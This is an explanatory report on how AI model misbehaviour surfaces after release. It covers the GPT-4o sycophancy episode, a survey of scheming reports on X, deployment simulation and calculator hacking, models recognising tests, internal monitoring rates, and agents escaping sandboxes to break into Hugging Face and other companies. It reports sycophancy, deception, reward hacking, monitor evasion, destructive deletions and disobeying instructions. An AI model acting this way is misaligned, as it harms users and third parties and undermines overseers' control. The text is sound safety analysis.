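Most of what outsiders know about released models comes from screenshots on social media, news stories and lawsuits. Some problems have come to light this way within days, and others only after years.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, most ChatGPT users talked to GPT-4o. OpenAI began releasing an update to it on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the new version fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

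Before the release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and its safety tests concentrated on what a malicious user might do with the model. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other people's. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it.

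Users took about two days to notice the problem with the new version of ChatGPT. They posted screenshots of it praising absurd business ideas and applauding someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. On Sunday 27 April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded on X that the model had become too sycophantic. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had also been monitoring its own usage data and feedback over the weekend, so its response can't be attributed to the screenshots alone.

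The A/B test involved real users but missed a fault that the public found quickly after the release. The test measured things like thumbs-up ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to a model that flatters them. OpenAI had also used such ratings to train the update, so the flattery that the training had encouraged was likely to score well in the test. After the release, people could show their conversations to others, and a reply that pleases its recipient can look ridiculous to a stranger.

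The episode only partly supports public deployment as a way of detecting problems, because testers inside OpenAI had already noticed that something was wrong. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, the programmer Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and the A/B test more weight than the testers' concerns. A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem too, and OpenAI said it would add some. But the company could hardly have learned without real users how many of them had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it called one of the biggest lessons of the episode.

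### Searching X for scheming

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for rarer behaviour across all AI models. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the study. They define scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the developer or user intends. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be covert or misaligned without being both, such as openly disobeying an instruction.

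1. Software collected 3,391,950 posts made on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained either a word associated with scheming (such as "sabotage") or a sign of alarm (such as "yikes" or a skull emoji), and included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant and kept anything doubtful. This left 183,420 posts. The study's abstract calls them transcripts, but the researchers treat them only as reports that may or may not be credible.
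3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including any images, and gave the evidence a score from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of the behaviour and meant that an ordinary error was a less likely explanation than something related to scheming. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. A program merged posts about the same event, and the researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts. They ended up with 698 incidents.

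The score combined how credible the evidence was with how serious the behaviour looked. A separate scale measured the harm done. Claude had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error if it couldn't decide. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

The incident that scored 8 involved an AI agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which had not explicitly asked for this. In another case, an agent pretended for seven hours to be a different company's model. In a third, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work. Most of the harm was minor or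 reversible, and in the worst cases it was hard to tell scheming from incompetence.

Two experts scored 52 posts to check Claude's scoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77. This is a good result, but 52 posts are far too few to reveal rare mistakes. If Claude wrongly gave a score of 5 to one irrelevant post in 500, that would produce about 370 false reports, or two fifths of the 895. Having experts read a random sample of the 895 would be a better check.

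### Whether the rise in incidents is real

The study counted 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI along with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Incidents grew by about 47% a month over the whole period, and by about 27% a month after the researchers controlled for both kinds of post. Neither chance nor a general increase in talk about AI can easily explain the increase in incidents.

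Greater use of AI agents could explain the rise in incidents, though. Fortune (2026) reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had more than 1.6 million weekly users in early March, over three times as many as a month earlier. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the use of all agents grew during the five months of the study. If it tripled, incidents per user rose only 1.6-fold, and if it grew fivefold, incidents per user did not rise.

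Publicity is another possible explanation. According to Metacast's *AI Reality Check* (2026), a summary of an episode of the computer scientist Cal Newport's podcast, Newport attributed the rise largely to OpenClaw, free software that lets people build their own agents with few safeguards, and to viral posts about it. Summify's *Can AI “Scheme”?*, a summary of the same episode, links the largest spike to a late-February post by Meta's director of AI alignment, whose agent had deleted her emails while she ordered it to stop.

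Newport is probably right about OpenClaw, but the viral post itself added little to the total, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged 112 posts about it into one incident. The post may still have prompted other people to report similar experiences, as news coverage did with Eltroxin. The researchers also missed some duplicates. They counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, although two were later reports of events they had already counted and another was a round-up of several agents' mistakes.

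Later figures make it even harder to attribute the trend to changes in the models. The centre now runs the count continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). June's total was therefore about half that of the study's last month. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than five million weekly Codex users at the start of June, three times the March figure. If use of other agents grew at the same rate and the Observatory kept its method, reports per user fell by more than 80% in three months and then almost doubled in one. The fall is much more likely to have happened because people became less inclined to post about incidents, though the models may also have improved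 a little.

The researchers acknowledge most of these problems. They write that the rise could reflect more capable models, wider use or changes in what people report, and that they would need the total number of interactions to estimate how prone a model is to scheme. They searched only X, where technology workers are over-represented, and many professionals cannot publish what happens at work. Screenshots can be fake, and some cases rest on a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced its behaviour. The study is best read as good evidence that these behaviours occur in ordinary use, but poor evidence of how often they occur.

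### Complaints about Claude in 2025

In August and September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Some accused Anthropic of secretly weakening its models to save computing power. On 17 September Anthropic denied this, but disclosed that three faults in its systems had been degrading answers.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Two other faults began around 25 August. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other could exclude the most likely next word when a model generated text.

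Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in user feedback. Its own tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people repeatedly got poor responses while others saw nothing wrong and dismissed their complaints.

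The users were right that something had changed, but they could not have identified the cause, because the model's name had stayed the same. Anthropic seems to have fixed problems faster when the symptoms looked stranger. It took eight days to reverse the change behind the stray Thai and Chinese characters, but a month to release a fix for the misdirected requests, which only made some answers worse.

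### Chatbots and mental-health crises

Users notice a stray Thai character immediately, but they may not notice a chatbot encouraging a delusion over weeks, because each message can seem kind. They may also value the conversations and not want to complain. Relatives often see the transcripts only after a crisis, so the first evidence of this behaviour came from outside the conversations.

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's launch, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company that October. In May and June 2025, journalists at *Rolling Stone*, *The New York Times* and elsewhere described a series of people with delusions involving chatbots. That August Keith Sakata,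 a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said he had seen a dozen people that year who had been hospitalised after losing touch with reality in connection with AI. The same month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died in April sued OpenAI. They had found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone after his death.

In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published its first estimates of how common such conversations were. In a typical week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

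The numbers far exceed the few cases that had reached courts or newspapers, but they count people who seemed to be in distress while using ChatGPT, many of whom would have been ill or suicidal without it. Like heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib, these crises are common enough that a large number of them proves little about the cause. Researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use a chatbot heavily, which neither the lawsuits nor OpenAI's percentages allow. The cases did draw attention to a harm that the usual measures of user satisfaction would have missed.

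### What incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, collects reports like these, mainly from the news. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries added from May to July 2026. They range from fraud with cloned voices to robotaxis on railway tracks, and only 11 are in the group for chatbots and risks such as self-harm or violence. One, added more than a year after the event, concerns a Californian man who attempted suicide in March 2025 after GPT-4o allegedly reinforced his delusions. If the allegation is correct, the problem predated the sycophantic update, so withdrawing that update could not have solved it.

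Even famous cases can be added to the database late. The deletion of the Meta director's emails in February 2026 was not added until May at the earliest. Atherton also warns against treating clusters of entries as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same batch, for example, has many cases from Kosovo because reports of fake election videos there prompted a search through older local news.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has a much larger collection of about 18,700 incidents and hazards, which software compiles from news articles. Its size is a poor guide to its coverage of any one problem, because a single entry can cover hundreds of cases. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers the nearly 700 cases in *Scheming in the wild*, and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers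 more than 300 cases from July. The software labelled most of the news articles about *Scheming in the wild* as describing an incident, but one as describing only a hazard, on the grounds that no direct harm had been reported.

A fourth collection, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, is very small but much more detailed. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. It found 18 in its own evaluations and took 24 from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the other two anonymously.

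| Collection | Where cases come from | Size | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Mostly news reports, chosen by editors | Numbered up to 1,697 | Long delays, and coverage that depends on what editors search for |
| OECD monitor | News articles, sorted by software | About 18,700 incidents and hazards | One entry can cover hundreds of cases |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X | Over 1,600 in 2026 by the end of July | Few reports from people outside software development |
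| METR | Its own evaluations and developers' documents | 44 | Cases that developers missed or did not disclose |

None of the four includes the number of times people used the models, so none can be used to calculate a rate. Combining them would not help much, because the first three all miss any harm that no one noticed and made public.

### What users miss

METR's 44 cases give some idea of what those blind spots contain. In 25, the agent both exceeded its instructions and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even if the user had looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. Most of these cases came from people who could read the full record of what an agent did. Thirteen involved Mythos Preview, which the public could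 not use.

The cases on X mostly involve behaviour that users easily notice or want to share, such as an agent emptying an inbox or insulting a stranger. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear case of a model whose stated reasoning differed from its real reasoning, and they suggest that such differences may be too subtle for users to notice.

Some harms become visible only when someone compares many cases. If a model gives slightly worse medical advice in Portuguese than in English, each Portuguese speaker sees a sensible-looking answer and has nothing to compare it with. Delay can also make a harm hard to trace. If a coding agent leaves a security hole in a program and a criminal finds it a year later, the programmer may not remember which model wrote that line. And when one agent gives work to another, there may be no user to notice a problem, however many people have access to the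 model.

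## What developers measure in their own traffic

A developer has records of millions of conversations, often including the model's written reasoning. It can run the same check on all of them and make comparisons that no single user can. OpenAI has used such records to forecast how new models will behave after release. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published what their monitors found when their own staff used new models.

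### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tested deployment simulation on the GPT-5 series in five steps.

1. They picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the old model. They kept each conversation up to the chosen message and deleted the rest.
2. The new model wrote the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
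3. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed before.
4. The researchers added any new kinds to their list and fixed the instructions that another model, GPT-5 Thinking, would use to recognise each one. The share of replies that it marked was the forecast.
5. After the release, they applied the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

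Suppose a user asked the old model to check a contract, then asked whether it had looked at the appendix. The simulation keeps both of the user's messages and the old model's first answer, and has the new model answer the second message. This shows whether the new model would be honest about the appendix.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, OpenAI staff, API use and conversations with attached files, so the results cover only part of what people do with these models. It tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were replies that OpenAI forbids, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished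 work the model had not done.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were a real test, because the researchers made the others after the fact. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Among the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%). The existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, got 7 right (54%). Part of this gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the tests' six misses. The tests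 had found no extremist replies from any of the models, so they couldn't show a change. Without those three cases, the simulation would have got 9 out of 10 right and the tests 7 out of 10.

The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would typically be about 7 or 15. Across 60 pairs of behaviour and model, the correlation between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

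That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the study's figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming that rates stay the same between releases, but on average it was no better. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours. These included 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so a developer can't tell which of the simulation's forecasts to use instead of the previous release's rates.

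The table shows six of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting facts the model believed false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
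| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is in the first row, where the simulation predicted almost exactly that false statements about tools would become three times as common. But a developer relying on the prediction in the fourth row would have expected emotional dependence to fall slightly, when it actually rose to two and a half times its earlier level.

### Calculator hacking

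The worst forecast, in the last row, was too low by a factor of 21. Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. For example, if a user asks what a rent of £900 will be after a 4% rise, the model might say it looked up the answer when it only multiplied two numbers. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means getting a good score in training without doing what the score was meant to measure. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1.

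When the researchers later simulated the release of GPT-5.1 using conversations with GPT-5, their audit detected calculator hacking. A developer could therefore have found the fault before release by running the same simulation. The result also shows that replaying old conversations can reveal behaviour that is absent from them, even if no one has written a test for it.

This is still only one success, and it was an easy one, because the researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit, and in GPT-5.1 it was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. They describe the result as limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

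An audit of 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. Assuming the audit recognises anything that turns up at least ten times, it could rule out new kinds that occur in more than about one in 35,000 replies. A behaviour just below that rate would still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies.

The large error for GPT-5.4 seems to have come from the simulation's technical set-up. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the users' requests were the same, any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the replay. They concluded that with a perfectly realistic replay, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the simulation was least accurate for a behaviour that depends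 on a tool, and people increasingly use these models with tools.

### Whether models recognise a simulation

Williams and colleagues also measured how often a model mistakes real conversations for tests. They had GPT-5.2 read records of its own behaviour and class each one as real use or an evaluation. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional evaluations. It often relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misjudged came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

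The researchers also checked GPT-5.2's written reasoning for mentions of how someone might grade or monitor it. They found them in 62% of the records from tests for scheming and 76% of those from tests for reward hacking, but in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones.

Newer models have the same tendency. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity in records from its main behavioural tests, and in about 29% of them found signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo said the model recognised tests so often that its low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

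The 5% figures don't prove that a model could never distinguish a simulation from real use, because GPT-5.2 judged one record at a time and never had to choose between a real and a simulated version. The researchers did run this harder test for coding agents. An unreleased model can't safely run commands on live systems during a test, so another model simulated the results of its commands. At first, a judge shown a real record and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulating model more information, including the original record and a copy of the code as it was at the time, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% that guessing would produce.

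OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reported a figure of 42% with the new model as the judge. Simulations may have to keep improving just to stay convincing to more capable models.

### What old conversations leave out

A replay is unlikely to reveal failures that are very rare relative to the size of its sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

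Replaying more conversations would help with rare failures but not with new abilities, such as being reliable enough to run a company's payroll. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from a series of fairly similar models and don't show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

The simulations also covered only the next reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but a single reply probably cannot capture a delusion that a user and a chatbot build up over weeks. The model that marked the replies also often relied on the new model's written reasoning to tell a lie from a mistake. If future models show less of their reasoning, a marking model with the same instructions will detect less dishonesty, even if the models are just as dishonest.

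Deployment simulation depends on earlier public releases. The realistic conversations used to test GPT-5.4 existed only because OpenAI had released GPT-5.2. A company that had never released a model would have no such conversations, and one that stopped releasing models would have to rely on increasingly old ones. The age of the conversations probably matters, because the rate of a typical behaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during this time, so not all of this variation came from users. The researchers still suspect that they should have used only the most recent conversations.

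A company could instead replay its own staff's work. OpenAI did this with 120,000 records of employees using GPT-5.4 as a coding agent, and the replay suggested that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories. Such forecasts help a company decide how to use a model internally but, as OpenAI cautions, they are a poor guide to how it will behave with the public, because employees and the public use it so differently.

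### A public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations. Its creators collected them between April 2023 and May 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a given behaviour, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

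Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. WildChat prompts also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a similar rate to real use, even though people had written them at least a year before that model existed. An outside researcher with access to GPT-5.1 could therefore have found this fault without OpenAI's data.

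The predictions were far worse for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as claiming to have finished a task or promising to work in the background, with errors about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have two user messages or fewer, and 3% consist only of a greeting. They contain little of the long work with tools that people now give to agents. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, though removing it made the predictions' average error only slightly larger.

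Sheahan and Carroll then replayed 10,000 of the conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and GPT-5.4's judgements ranked them in almost the same order as Petri's scores. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about dangerous behaviour, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that it could equally mean that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. GPT-5.4 may also favour other OpenAI models, although a different OpenAI judge produced nearly the same ranking.

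### What monitors found in internal use

OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their staff's real work with new models, so they do not need to simulate anything. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives rates for several behaviours that its monitoring found. Most of the cases came from earlier versions of the model.

| Behaviour in internal use | Rate |
|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction to finish a task | Under 0.01% of outputs |
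| Starting other agents with more freedom than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% of outputs |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% of outputs |
| Putting confidential material where outsiders could reach it | Under 0.0002% of outputs |
| Clearly covering up what it had done | Under one in a million coding sessions |

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in all. It found no clear dishonesty or cover-ups in the final version, and no overtly malicious actions or long-running deception in any version.

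Anthropic's 24-hour stress test before wide internal use had found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing aims of its own. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic explains that its automated tests imitate very long sessions poorly, that the worst behaviour was rare, and that a small group of testers could not match the variety of real work. It adjusted the model's training several times in response to what monitoring found, which partly explains the low rates for the final version.

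A small trial of Mythos Preview with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents of this kind. However, the partners had used the model much less, and Anthropic does not say whether anyone reviewed their records. For this model, monitored internal use revealed more than early limited release did.

OpenAI has monitored internal use on a larger scale. In March 2026 it described five months of monitoring that covered tens of millions of records of coding agents at work. Its monitor grades misbehaviour by severity. The top level is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI later reported that only artificial tests had triggered it. If 30 million real records contained no such case, the rule of three would put the rate at no more than one in 10 million, provided the monitor would have recognised every such action.

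The level below covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI's simulations suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would do such things more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use showed increases of about the same size. This is some of the better evidence that simulation works for agents. However, some of the replayed records came from staff using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so the result was not a pure forecast.

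### What a low rate can mean

The size of these rates depends heavily on the unit. Anthropic gives most of its figures as a share of outputs, and an agent may produce hundreds of outputs during one task. If each task takes 200 outputs and a model tries to get around a restriction in 0.01% of them, up to 2% of tasks could include an attempt. The real share is probably lower, because a model that meets an obstacle often tries several times in the same task.

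A behaviour may also be rare only because staff seldom create the conditions for it. Anthropic says that cover-ups might be more common in other kinds of use. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes real internal use as immune to evaluation awareness but less varied than other sources of evidence, so it may not reveal behaviour that emerges only in strange or extreme situations. The report gives the example of an exercise in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model to put faults into code under particular conditions, and its pre-release checks failed to catch the model. Those conditions were plausible for real users but did not arise in its own staff's work, so internal use would have produced a rate of zero.

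Finally, a count can fall because misbehaviour has become harder to recognise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is better behaved. But the company found that Astra's written reasoning, which its monitors partly rely on, is less likely to include incriminating information. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to the monitors missing more misbehaviour. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

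With Astra, OpenAI also extended this kind of monitoring to all public use that involves tools, the arrangement with the best chance of detecting a rare behaviour in the worked example. Anthropic also learns of strange behaviour from customers' thumbs-down ratings, emails and social media posts. Those reports can reveal harm that happens after a conversation ends, such as a file found missing the next day. A monitor reading only the conversation might have classified it as harmless.

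## Incidents in internal use and testing: who noticed, and when

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of several incidents. Most include enough dates to show how long a serious case can go unnoticed, which a rate of misbehaviour doesn't show. Only one account is mainly about internal use. Most of the other incidents happened in evaluations, which both companies had monitored much less closely than their staff's everyday work.

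| Incident | When it happened | Setting | Who noticed first | Time until someone noticed | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model takes unwanted actions | Some weeks before 20 July | Limited internal use, with one example from an evaluation | OpenAI | Not published | At least several weeks |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Evaluation | Hugging Face | About two days, but nine for OpenAI to learn that its models were responsible | Five days, but ten for OpenAI's role |
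| Three Claude models break into outside systems | From April | Evaluations built by a partner | Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest | Six days longer |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | Evaluation built by the same partner | Anthropic | About seven months | More than seven months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | 18 July | Automated tasks on random web pages | Anthropic | At most 81 days | 83 days |

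### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods, and a limited group of staff used it under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

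OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reads a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing its account on 20 July.

The clearest example comes from an evaluation. OpenAI had asked the model to find a faster way of training a small language model and to post the result only on the company's Slack. The task came from a public contest whose instructions are to post entries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted its result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Those contestants probably noticed a clever method but not that a model had disobeyed its instructions.

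Here, monitoring a few users was enough to find a common behaviour. But OpenAI doesn't give the dates of the events or the number of sessions, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the company noticed.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying some of the work in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it ran, so its low rating may be partly due to luck.

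### Two accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was a research model that it never intended to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold with safeguards. OpenAI had turned some safeguards off to measure the most the models could do. AI agents running on these models got out of the test environment. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers, might have the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

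The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, but it found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security warnings, detected the intrusion. The company knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model it used. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* states that the agents entered the company's main systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives 9 July as the start of the attack, because the records Hugging Face recovered also cover the agents' preparations elsewhere.

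Hugging Face tried to analyse those records with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own machines.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, and that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. Both claims are true, but they refer to different events. OpenAI's technical report in August dated its internal alert to 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended. The alert concerned later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and nobody at first connected it with Hugging Face. A reader of the July statement could easily have concluded that OpenAI had spotted the break-in as it happened.

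OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left behind. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again so that the credentials could be cancelled, but Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the intrusion.

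OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving notes for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the service offline and fixed the weakness, and hacking tests resumed two days later. The people in charge of incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating with each other, or why that mattered.

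People noticed the behaviour three times before the intrusion but didn't recognise a pattern, which is the fourth step in the chain from an event to public knowledge. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but the alerts in June and July also reached people who could have acted on them. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the experiment if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and this change may matter more than the improved monitors.

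### Anthropic's searches of its own records

OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to start looking for similar cases on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, three days after it began notifying the victims.

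All three incidents happened in evaluations built by Irregular, an outside partner. Claude's task was to break into a fictional target, and it was told it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. Anthropic later said that it had also deleted records.
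- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site that programmers use. Fifteen systems ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials taken from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

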